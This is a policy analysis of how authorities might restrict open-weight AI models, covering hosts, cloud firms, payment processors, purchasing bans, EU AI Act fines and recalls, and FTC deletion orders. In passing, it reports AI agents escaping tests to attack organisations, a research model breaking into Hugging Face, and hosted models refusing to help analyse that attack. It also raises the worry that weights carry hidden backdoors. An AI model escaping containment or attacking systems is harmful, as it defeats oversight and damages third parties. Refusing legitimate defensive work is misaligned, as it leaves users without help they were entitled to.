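Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports an inconsistency only when the uploader has made an explicit claim about ancestry, because a blank field is not a false claim. If every uploader had to name a parent model or declare that there was none, dishonest uploaders could still lie, but investigators could use a strong match with M to disprove the lie. An authority could then penalise the false declaration, if it could find the uploader.

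The main difficulty is the models already online. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million in July 2026, and many of their uploaders have probably lost interest. Deleting every model without a record would destroy much harmless work, while a rule for new uploads alone would leave the existing gaps. A sensible compromise would require records for new uploads and for older models that people still download often. The rule would not cover copies that people pass directly to one another, or sites that ignore it.

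## Acting against hosts, cloud companies and business users

An authority that has identified copies of Model M cannot visit 10,000 downloaders, many of them abroad. But it can often reach the companies they depend on: websites that offer the files, cloud companies that rent out chips, payment firms, app stores, and businesses that use M openly. Acting against these companies makes M harder to find or run. How much harder depends mostly on how easily people can do without these companies.

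| | How concentrated | What it can usually see | Where users can go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | A few sites hold most public models | The files, the uploader's account, the number of downloads | Other sites, file-sharing networks, a borrowed drive |
| Cloud company | A few very large firms and many small ones | The customer and the chips used; the model too, if the company runs it | Foreign firms, or their own chips |
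| Payment firm | Two card networks dominate outside China | Who gets paid, but rarely for which file | Cryptocurrency, or free downloads |
| App store | Two stores serve nearly all phones outside China | The app and its description, but not always the model behind it | Websites and desktop software |
| Business user | Many thousands of separate firms | Its own software, if it keeps good records | Another model |

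### Who needs a cloud to run M

Cloud companies matter because M is so large. The next table compares M with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and two smaller invented models: N, which Company R trained on M's answers, and P, the image generator. It assumes four-bit compression, $25,000 to buy an H100 chip or $2 an hour to rent one, and $2,000 for a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Size of the weights | Chips needed, at least | Cost to buy | Cost to rent |
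|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s | $450,000 | $36 an hour |
| M | 200 GB | 3 H100s | $75,000 | $6 an hour |
| N | 10 GB | One gaming card | $2,000 | Rarely necessary |
| P | 6 GB | One gaming card | $2,000 | Rarely necessary |

Buying the chips to run M becomes cheaper than renting them only after 12,500 hours of use, or about 17 months without a break. Most people who want to use M will therefore rent chips or pay a company to run it for them. Large hospitals, banks and governments may already own enough chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly argues that open weights protect countries from losing access to closed models only if those countries have the hardware to serve a model of that size.

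A patient user can avoid the cloud without buying H100s. A workstation with 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory can hold the 200-gigabyte compressed version of M, but because M is a dense model, the machine has to read all of it for every word-piece it produces. If the memory delivers 200 gigabytes a second, that means about one word-piece a second. This is far too slow for Clinic D, but perhaps fast enough for a criminal who can leave the machine running overnight.

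An authority can therefore exert some control over M through cloud companies, but almost none over N or P, which run on a home computer. For small models, the download site is usually the only intermediary worth pursuing.

### Download sites and the LLaMA leak

The operator of a download site can see which account uploaded a file and can stop offering the file within minutes. The operator may also know who downloaded it. According to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), open-weight developers often require people to give contact details and accept a use policy before downloading a model. An authority could use these records to identify and warn people who downloaded a restricted model, provided they gave their real names.

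Meta tried to limit access in this way in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file directly to one another, so there was no central server to switch off. Meta sent takedown requests to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face, but the torrent kept working. Within days, a programmer had released software that ran a compressed version of the smallest model on a laptop.

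The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as M, so M would be slower to share but not much harder. Nobody knows how many people obtained the leaked weights, or how many more would have done so without the takedowns. In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which removed most of the reason to look for the leaked version. The episode is good evidence that takedowns cannot recover a leaked model, but it is little evidence of whether they reduce how many people use it.

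### What the law requires of a host

Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a host is not liable for illegal content that its users store if it does not know about the content and removes it promptly once it finds out. The AI Act expressly leaves this protection intact. So even if Lab L broke the AI Act by publishing M, Host H would not share the liability merely for storing the files.

Anyone can notify H of illegal content, but a notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about an app that advertises undressing children easily meets that standard. A notice about M probably does not, because M's legality may depend on whether L ran the right tests, which H cannot tell from the files. An authority would do better to send H a formal order that names the files and gives the legal grounds. The Digital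 Services Act requires a host to report what it did in response to such an order.

The Digital Services Act also bars governments from making hosts monitor everything they store. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's highest court allowed an order to remove identical copies of an unlawful post, and equivalent ones if the host did not have to assess them independently. By analogy, an authority could order H to delete every file with the same hash as M. An order to search millions of models for derivatives of M is more doubtful, because most detection methods produce flags that someone then has to judge.

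American hosts have broader protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else supplied, which probably includes an uploaded model. The main exceptions are federal crimes and intellectual property. Meta relied on copyright in its LLaMA takedowns. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't cover the models that make them.

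### Image models made to depict real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how much of this material was openly available. They first collected every model on Civitai, a site that specialises in image models, that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, with a total of 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four-fifths of the models were labelled as adapters. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

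The researchers suggest that banning the most active uploaders could reduce the supply. One account had posted 975 of the models, but that is less than 3% of the total. Of the 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 had posted one model each. The remaining 1,406 had posted about 93% of the models, an average of about 23 each, so Civitai would have had to ban hundreds of people to make much difference, and they could have opened new accounts.

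The second part of the study covered widely used variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues read the variants' names and descriptions to decide which were meant to depict real people. They found 1,884 of 10,191 (18%) on Civitai and 197 of 5,158 (4%) on Hugging Face. About 96% of the people depicted were women.

At the time, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its own pages, but not models that could make such pictures elsewhere. This difference may explain part of the gap, but Civitai also attracts more people who make pictures, and the study used different download thresholds for the two sites.

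Active enforcement seems to have worked better. Civitai strictly prohibited photorealistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models designed to make them. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and was removing five to ten such models a month. But the study covered only public downloads, so it could not show whether those uploaders had moved to private groups.

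Removing an adapter does not stop someone from making another. According to guides the study cites, someone can train one in about 15 minutes with 20 pictures of a person and a 24-gigabyte graphics card. A takedown therefore mainly affects people who would download an adapter but not train their own. That may be a large group, since the 34,439 models were downloaded more than 400 times each on average.

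### Payment firms and app stores

In May 2025, within days of its card processor cutting off service, Civitai banned all models made to depict real people. No regulator had ordered the ban, but the site said that prospective payment partners required it.

Hawkins and colleagues found that users had tipped the makers of the deepfake models about 1.5 million units of Civitai's currency, worth only roughly $1,500. The payment processor had leverage because Civitai needed card payments for the rest of its business. A payment firm has no such leverage over a torrent or a hobbyist's free site.

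Many of the banned models soon reappeared. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that users had saved from Civitai, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted seven months earlier. Others may have gone to sites that nobody counted, and the ban did not affect copies already on people's computers. Still, someone looking for a particular model could no longer be sure of finding it in one well-organised catalogue.

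Payment firms are a convenient way to put pressure on sites, but they are poorly suited to deciding what should be legal. A processor may drop a whole site because of a small part of its content, without giving reasons or offering an appeal, and lawful artists then lose their income along with the people making deepfakes. The law mostly leaves this choice to the processor unless sanctions apply. An official who wanted to suppress a lawful model could also privately pressure payment firms, avoiding the court review that a formal ban would face.

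App stores have similar power over phones. Apple and Google can remove an app that undresses people in photographs, and casual users are unlikely to search hard for a replacement. The stores are less useful against M. It is too large to run on any phone, so an app that uses it sends the user's text to a server, and the store may be unable to tell which model the server runs. On ordinary computers, people can avoid the stores altogether by running small models locally with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio.

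### What happened when courts blocked piracy sites

The best evidence on whether users move elsewhere comes from film and television piracy. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in May 2012, 19 more sites in late 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Brett Danaher and colleagues, 2020) uses British households' browsing records to compare people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. This comparison helps separate the effect of the blocks from a general change in viewing habits.

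Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services. People visited other piracy sites instead, or used virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. When the courts blocked 53 sites at once, the affected users pirated less and used legal subscription services 7% to 12% more. Blocks in 2013 had a similar effect.

If three sites offer M, an order against one will therefore probably send people to the other two. An order against all three would make them search for a copy of uncertain origin, and many would choose another model instead. Blocking can reduce new downloads more than use by existing holders, because someone who has downloaded M never has to return to the site, while a television viewer wants something new every week and meets the block each time. The study also measured ordinary households, and a person planning a cyberattack has a stronger reason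 to keep looking.

### What cloud companies can see

Some cloud companies run M themselves and sell its answers, so they know which model they are offering and can withdraw it. Others rent out chips on which customers run whatever they like. These companies know who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but a customer running M on three H100s looks much like one forecasting the weather on them. They could inspect customers' files, but banks and hospitals rent chips on the understanding that the provider will not.

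Sharma notes that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot cannot collect money from everyone who runs K3 in private, but it can find a large firm that advertises the model for sale, and a regulator could too.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions that offer the necessary chips. This concentration matters a great deal to a company that wants to serve M to millions of people, but much less to a single attacker, who needs three chips and can rent them from a small firm in any of the 30 countries.

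American rules on cloud companies have mostly been meant to stop Chinese developers from training models on rented chips. An earlier plan, described in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*, would have made cloud companies check who their foreign customers were, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the Commerce Department still had few tools to restrict remote access to data centres inside the United States, because selling computing to a company operating in the country is not an export, even if the company's parent is foreign.

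The government has since begun to close this gap. In June two members of Congress announced a bill to help cloud companies flag and report suspicious use, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). In November the administration issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Identity checks of this kind could help investigators identify who rented the machines used in an attack, but a cloud company could not use them to detect that an American customer was running M.

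Gomes would move the checks into the chips, which could then prove what kind of work they were doing or block large jobs that nobody had verified. That would cover private machines as well as clouds. But Gomes acknowledges that the millions of chips already in use lack these features, and that people may object to hardware that reports on its owner.

### Business users and government purchasing

There are too many businesses to inspect one by one, but most obey the law, keep accounts and have something to lose. Many now use Chinese models. The trade magazine Open Source For You reports that these models handle 45% to 46% of the text that businesses send through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Customers who choose a marketplace probably switch models more readily than most, so the share elsewhere may be lower. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) attributes the models' appeal to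 their low cost and to being easy to train further.

Estimates for start-ups vary widely. A July 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. In a survey by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, just under half of the founders who responded used open-weight models from any country. The 80% may originally have described only start-ups that already used open models, which would make the two figures compatible.

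Companies may not know which AI models they are running. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee spent seven months investigating the use of Chinese models, with documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product that does not disclose the model's origin. Replacing such a model can take months. The committees grouped their recommendations under five headings, one of which is knowing what is running.

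The United States has so far acted mainly through its own purchasing, which doesn't require it to prove that nobody else should use a product. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models is a limit on government purchasing, and that a true ban on downloads may not be lawful.

| Measure | Who has to act | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Defence law of December 2025 | The Pentagon, which had 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems | Other agencies, and other Chinese developers |
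| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, from 30 June 2026 | Defence buyers, who may not contract with Alibaba, Baidu and 186 others | Free downloads of the same companies' models |
| Homeland Security order of 24 July 2026 | Civilian agencies, which must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have | National security systems, and private companies' own use |

Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) describes the list. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen family of open-weight models, denied any military ties. A ban on contracts with Alibaba does little to restrict Qwen's distribution, since nobody needs a contract to download the models.

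The Homeland Security order goes further than the contract ban because it extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order rests on a 2018 law about supply-chain security, and agencies can ask for exceptions. If a similar order named M, a federal hospital would have to remove Clinic D's system, even though D got the model from Firm F and may never have heard of L. Someone would first have to tell the hospital that the system contained M.

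Not all of the government's reasons for banning DeepSeek apply equally to open weights. According to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), one reason is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities could access sensitive American data. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's hosted service, but weights on an agency's own computers send nothing to China by themselves. In a letter reported by Semafor, Senator Tom Cotton raises a concern that does apply to downloaded weights, arguing that a model may contain hidden backdoors that an audit would miss. He calls for a ban covering government contractors as well as agencies.

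Very little is known about compliance. The Homeland Security order took effect in July, but the public learned of it only in October. No published figures appear to show how many agencies had DeepSeek products, how many have removed them or how many obtained exceptions. An agency can search its purchase records for DeepSeek's name within a day, but finding a renamed derivative inside a supplier's software is much harder, and even the supplier may not know it is there.

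Government purchasing rules can influence companies that don't sell to the government. Experts cited in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the ban to affect the choices of software firms and cloud providers. A software firm with both public and private customers may find it cheaper to drop DeepSeek altogether than to maintain two versions of its product.

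Earlier bans on Chinese equipment show how expensive and slow removal can be when a government acts late. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from rural telephone networks. The approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work was still unfinished, according to Sharma. A company can replace a model more easily than a radio mast, unless it has built years of retraining and custom software around the model.

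### Whether a national ban would work

Some officials want to go beyond purchasing rules. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the White House had considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who did not want to hold back innovation stopped that plan and several others, but the release of Kimi K3 revived the idea. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had still not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation.

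Supporters of a ban can accept that copies of the model will keep circulating, because most people use large models through a company, and companies obey government orders. If American clouds stopped offering Kimi and American businesses stopped using it, most American use would end. Sources told Axios that the government might not need a formal ban, because purchasing rules, the threat of listing and public pressure on companies could produce much the same result more slowly.

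Opponents reply that such a ban would miss the people it most needs to reach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in comments reproduced on Slashdot, that he considers it ultimately impossible to ban open models. Tom's Hardware also calls a ban nearly impossible to enforce, since companies can run the models on their own machines.

Both sides can be right, because they are counting different users. Suppose 9,000 of M's 10,000 users depend on a host or cloud company and 1,000 run M on their own machines. After a ban, 7,200 of the 9,000 stop using M and the other 1,800 move to foreign providers. Total use falls by 72%, from 10,000 to 2,800. But if 20 of the original 10,000 users are criminals and only 2 of them stop, criminal use falls by just 10%. An investigator who could once have asked domestic companies for records on 9,000 users now has to ask foreign providers or do without.

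This last point is Gomes's main argument against restriction. Without a lawful and supervised alternative, Gomes argues, people would move to foreign clouds, informal channels and their own machines, where nobody can audit what they do. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had proof that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that some employees break workplace bans, but it combines suspicion with proof, concerns public chatbots rather than downloaded weights, and doesn't show how many employees obeyed. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, but here too nobody counted the buyers who were deterred.

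The harm to lawful users is easier to demonstrate. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, gives an example in an article for the Atlantic Council. After an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. A ban would have denied Hugging Face that model during an emergency. American start-ups would also pay more or settle for weaker models, while their competitors abroad kept access.

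Schnapper-Casteras also asks what a ban would mean for an American company running a Chinese model on local servers, for a version that an American start-up had improved, and for a derivative hosted in Europe. Exempting all three would make the ban easy to avoid, but covering them would require a reliable way to tell whether a model derives from a Chinese one, and would extend American law to European hosts. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that allied countries which adopted open models to avoid depending on American companies could then find those models under American control too.

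A hosting ban therefore makes more sense for some purposes than for others. A 72% fall in use achieves most of what the government wants if it is worried that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers or build hidden faults into their products. For cyberattacks, the 10% matters more. The House committees cite public reports that a hacker who broke into several large South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese attack tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American hosting ban would not have stopped someone who already had the weights and a few chips from running that model.

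Casual misuse falls somewhere in between. A teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate may give up if the first few sites don't offer a suitable model, so removing image models from popular sites can prevent real harm even though P runs on a home computer. Speed matters more for M, because its full weights take under two hours to download on a fast connection. If a government spends months publicly debating a ban, everyone who wants a copy has time to get one.

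## Investigating, fining and recalling

An authority can act against hosts and business users without the developer's help. A case against the developer takes longer because the authority has to find and prove a breach, then order a remedy the developer can carry out. Under the EU AI Act, such a case can end in a fine, a recall or both. The European Commission could fine Lab L much as it fines any other company, but L could not recall Model M the way a carmaker recalls a car.

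### Who investigates models and systems

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office and national authorities share responsibility for supervising AI systems. The July 2026 amendments made the Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. National authorities still supervise some of these, such as systems in regulated products and critical infrastructure. The Office also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

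| Target of the investigation | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Model M | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| A chat service that L builds on M | The AI Office |
| Clinic D's system, built on Firm F's version of M | A national authority |
| An undressing app built on another company's model | A national authority, unless the app is part of a very large platform |

Many national authorities started late. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission who their single contact point was. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in a Chinese-language report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

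The Office has stronger investigative powers over systems than over models. In a case about a system, it can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or up to €50,000 a day for a company that takes in €365 million a year. If the Office finds a breach, it can also recover the cost of its investigation (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Act's articles on models do not mention inspections. If L had an office in Paris, officials could search it for evidence about L's chat service, but they would have to ask L for evidence about M.

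### From a complaint to an order

Suppose D discovers that L left M's known dosing errors out of its documentation. Under the consolidated Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, a company that builds a system on a general-purpose model, as D did, can file a complaint against the model's provider. D must identify a contact point at L, describe the facts and say which rules it thinks L broke. A patient can't file this kind of complaint about M, but anyone can complain to a national authority about D's system. L's staff can use a confidential whistleblower tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

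The Office will usually talk to L before using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers "a first tool of choice". If these discussions fail, the Commission can send L a request for information that states the legal basis, the deadline and the possible fines. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the Commission can send a further request to a company that does not answer, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

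If L's answers are insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate M itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to a hosted model and to source code. It could download M, but would still need L's cooperation to see the training code and internal test results.

The Commission can then require L to correct its documentation, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall M. The Act calls these measures "requests", but L can be fined for ignoring one. The Commission can require L to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Act sets no such condition for a recall, but the Commission would have to show that a recall was necessary and appropriate. L can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

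A national case against D's system could move faster. If the authority finds a breach, it must give D no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If D does nothing, the authority can take the system off its national market. Other countries' authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the other authorities must restrict the system too.

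### The maximum fines

| Breach | Maximum fine | Maximum for a small or medium-sized firm |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model provider breaks its duties or ignores a request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The same |
| Anyone breaks a prohibition, such as the ban on undressing apps | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Whichever of the two is lower |

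These rules can have the odd result that a small firm faces a lower maximum fine for a more serious offence. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000 for selling an undressing app. If it published a general-purpose model without the required training summary, the maximum would be €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate and would probably impose far less.

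Before fining L, the Commission must find that L acted intentionally or negligently, and must send L its preliminary findings. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum fine for failing to answer a request as for other breaches, 3% of turnover or €15 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) instead gives a lower maximum for failing to answer, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

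### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office gained its full powers over models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent model theft and monitor use after release, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

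The Commission then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a spokesman was asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

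Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It does not appear to have fined any model provider or ordered a recall so far.

A case against either company would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Stanciuc's account suggests that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far.

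The Office also has few staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. In an open letter it co-wrote, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain also warns that the most demanding duties rest on what providers say about themselves, and calls for the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results.

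Four months without a fine is normal for a Commission case. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. That pace may be acceptable for a platform the Commission can keep supervising, but it is far too slow to stop an open-weight model from spreading.

### Colorado's penalties

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce Senate Bill 26-189, and can seek up to $20,000 per violation once the court lifts its suspension of enforcement. The state's consumer-protection law generally counts each affected consumer as a separate violation. If the Denver employer failed to notify 600 rejected applicants, the maximum penalty could be $12 million.

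The employer would probably pay much less, because the statute gives companies a period to cure a violation, and it could avoid a penalty by sending the missing notices in that time. A cure period is reasonable for late paperwork, since an applicant who gets the explanation a few weeks late can still use it. It would make little sense for a ban on publishing weights, because L could take M down within the period while 10,000 people kept their copies.

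### What a recall of weights can achieve

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means trying to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. If the Commission applied the same meanings to M, a withdrawal would require L to stop offering the weights, while a recall would require L to do something about the copies people already have.

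| What L can do | Whom it affects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Remove M's page | People who have not yet downloaded M | Copies on other sites and private machines |
| Warn known users | Careful users who gave real contact details | Anonymous users, and customers of F whom L does not know |
| End support | Users who rely on L for corrections | Every copy, now without repairs |
| Revoke the licence | Businesses that respect licences | Anyone who ignores them |

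L may not even be able to revoke the licence. Under Apache 2.0, for example, the copyright permission is irrevocable. Ending support could also do harm, since D might keep using M without learning of new flaws. L should therefore keep publishing warnings after it stops offering M.

Suppose Host H can contact 6,000 of the 10,000 people who downloaded M, and half of those it warns delete their copies. That removes 3,000 copies and leaves 7,000, not counting any that people have passed on. Drivers have good reason to respond to a recall for faulty brakes, but the 20 criminals among the downloaders would probably keep M because it is useful for attacking other people.

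The Commission could fine L for failing to carry out a recall only if L acted intentionally or negligently. L would have a good defence if it had taken every step it could. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining L over an earlier breach, such as publishing M without the required tests.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made several companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos from closed accounts. Everalbum had to destroy the models it had built from users' photos and confirm this under oath. The next year, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms built from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

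Such orders are practical when one company holds the model. The company knows where its copies are, and its managers risk prosecution if they lie about deleting them. For the same reason, Anthropic was able to shut down two hosted models quickly in June 2026.

The FTC went a little further in its 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition on shoppers. Rite Aid had to delete images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. A similar order could make L write to F and other downloaders it knew about, but it would not help with those L could not identify.

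The FTC would also need a different legal case against L. It acted against these companies mainly because of how they had collected or used people's data. It cannot order a company to delete a model merely because the model is dangerous, so it would have to show that L had treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, for example by lying about M's safety tests.

### What a fine is worth as a deterrent

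Since a recall cannot undo an open release, the prospect of a fine has to influence L before it publishes. A simple estimate of that influence is:

expected penalty = chance of a fine × size of the fine

A 2% chance of a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €300,000. If proper testing would cost L €500,000, L would save €200,000 on average by skipping the tests. Testing would be cheaper only if the chance of a fine exceeded 3.3% or the fine exceeded €25 million.

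| Who publishes the model | Most the authority could collect | Chance of a fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, with a turnover below €500 million | €15 million | 2% | €300,000 |
| L, if the AI Office had more investigators | €15 million | 10% | €1.5 million |
| A developer with a turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 2% | €12 million |
| Company R, with assets of only €1 million | €1 million | 2% | €20,000 |

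The 2% is an assumption, because the Office has no record of fines to estimate it from. The real chance probably varies a great deal. If an evaluation took four people three months, 36 staff could complete 36 evaluations a year. That might cover most of the models above the EU's 10^25 threshold, so L could expect some attention. The same staff could examine only a tiny fraction of smaller models such as R's Model N.

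The estimate leaves out lost customers and legal costs, which also discourage violations. But it uses the maximum fine, which authorities rarely impose. For a large company, the threat of losing access to the European market may matter more than any of these.

### Developers that an authority cannot reach

A fine is much less of a threat to a foreign developer with no money in the EU, because courts generally do not collect another government's penalties. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI a total of about €90 million. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it, and the authorities are not known to have collected the money.

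Requiring a local representative gives the authority someone to contact but does not guarantee that fines will be paid. The AI Act's fines cover representatives for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. Making representatives for general-purpose models liable would give them a reason to demand a deposit or refuse a careless client, but it would also make representation more expensive for honest developers. Many open-source developers are exempt from the requirement to have a representative.

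Duties on importers may work better for commercial use. Importers of high-risk systems already face fines under the Act if they break their duties, and legislators could extend these rules to companies that bring a foreign model into an EU product. Before selling the product, such a company would have to check that the model's documentation and test results existed. It would take the duty seriously because it has customers and assets in Europe. But it could not repair the model, and no importer is involved when someone downloads the weights at home.

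Regulators can also ask for help from the developer's own government, which can inspect the developer's offices and seize its money. This is most likely to work when both governments fear the same harm, such as a biological attack, and much less likely to work when the violation is a missing copyright summary. Christoph describes an international network, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, that is developing shared approaches to evaluation. Shared approaches could let one regulator rely on another's tests, but they would not make foreign courts collect fines.

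None of this helps much with an anonymous uploader. A national authority can order a host to hand over account details under the Digital Services Act, but a false name and a disposable email address may not identify the uploader. In that case, the authority can have the files taken down but has nobody to fine.

When a developer has dissolved, the authority knows who published the model but has nobody to carry out an order. In 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook data, to destroy that data and the algorithms derived from it, more than a year after the company had filed for bankruptcy. If L closed, nobody would have to warn M's users about new flaws. EU competition law sometimes lets the Commission fine the company that took over a business, but the AI Act does not say whether the same applies to model providers. A law could require L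 to deposit money before publishing and to name someone who would keep issuing warnings if it closed.

### Penalties that apply before release

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission when its model has crossed the compute threshold, but it does not require the developer to wait for an answer before publishing the model. A stricter law could require the developer to file its test results 30 days before release and make uploading the model without filing a breach in itself.

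The authority could detect this breach by comparing public uploads with its register, and would not have to prove that M was dangerous. If that raised the chance of a €15 million fine from 2% to 80%, the expected penalty would rise from €300,000 to €12 million. L would have a strong reason to file, and the authority would have 30 days to test M and order a delay if necessary.

The waiting period would delay harmless models too, so it should cover only the restricted class. Anonymous uploaders and some foreign developers would ignore it. In the EU, the rule would also have to state clearly that it applies to models still in development. If the research exemption protects everything a developer does before release, the Commission might have no breach to penalise until the weights were public.
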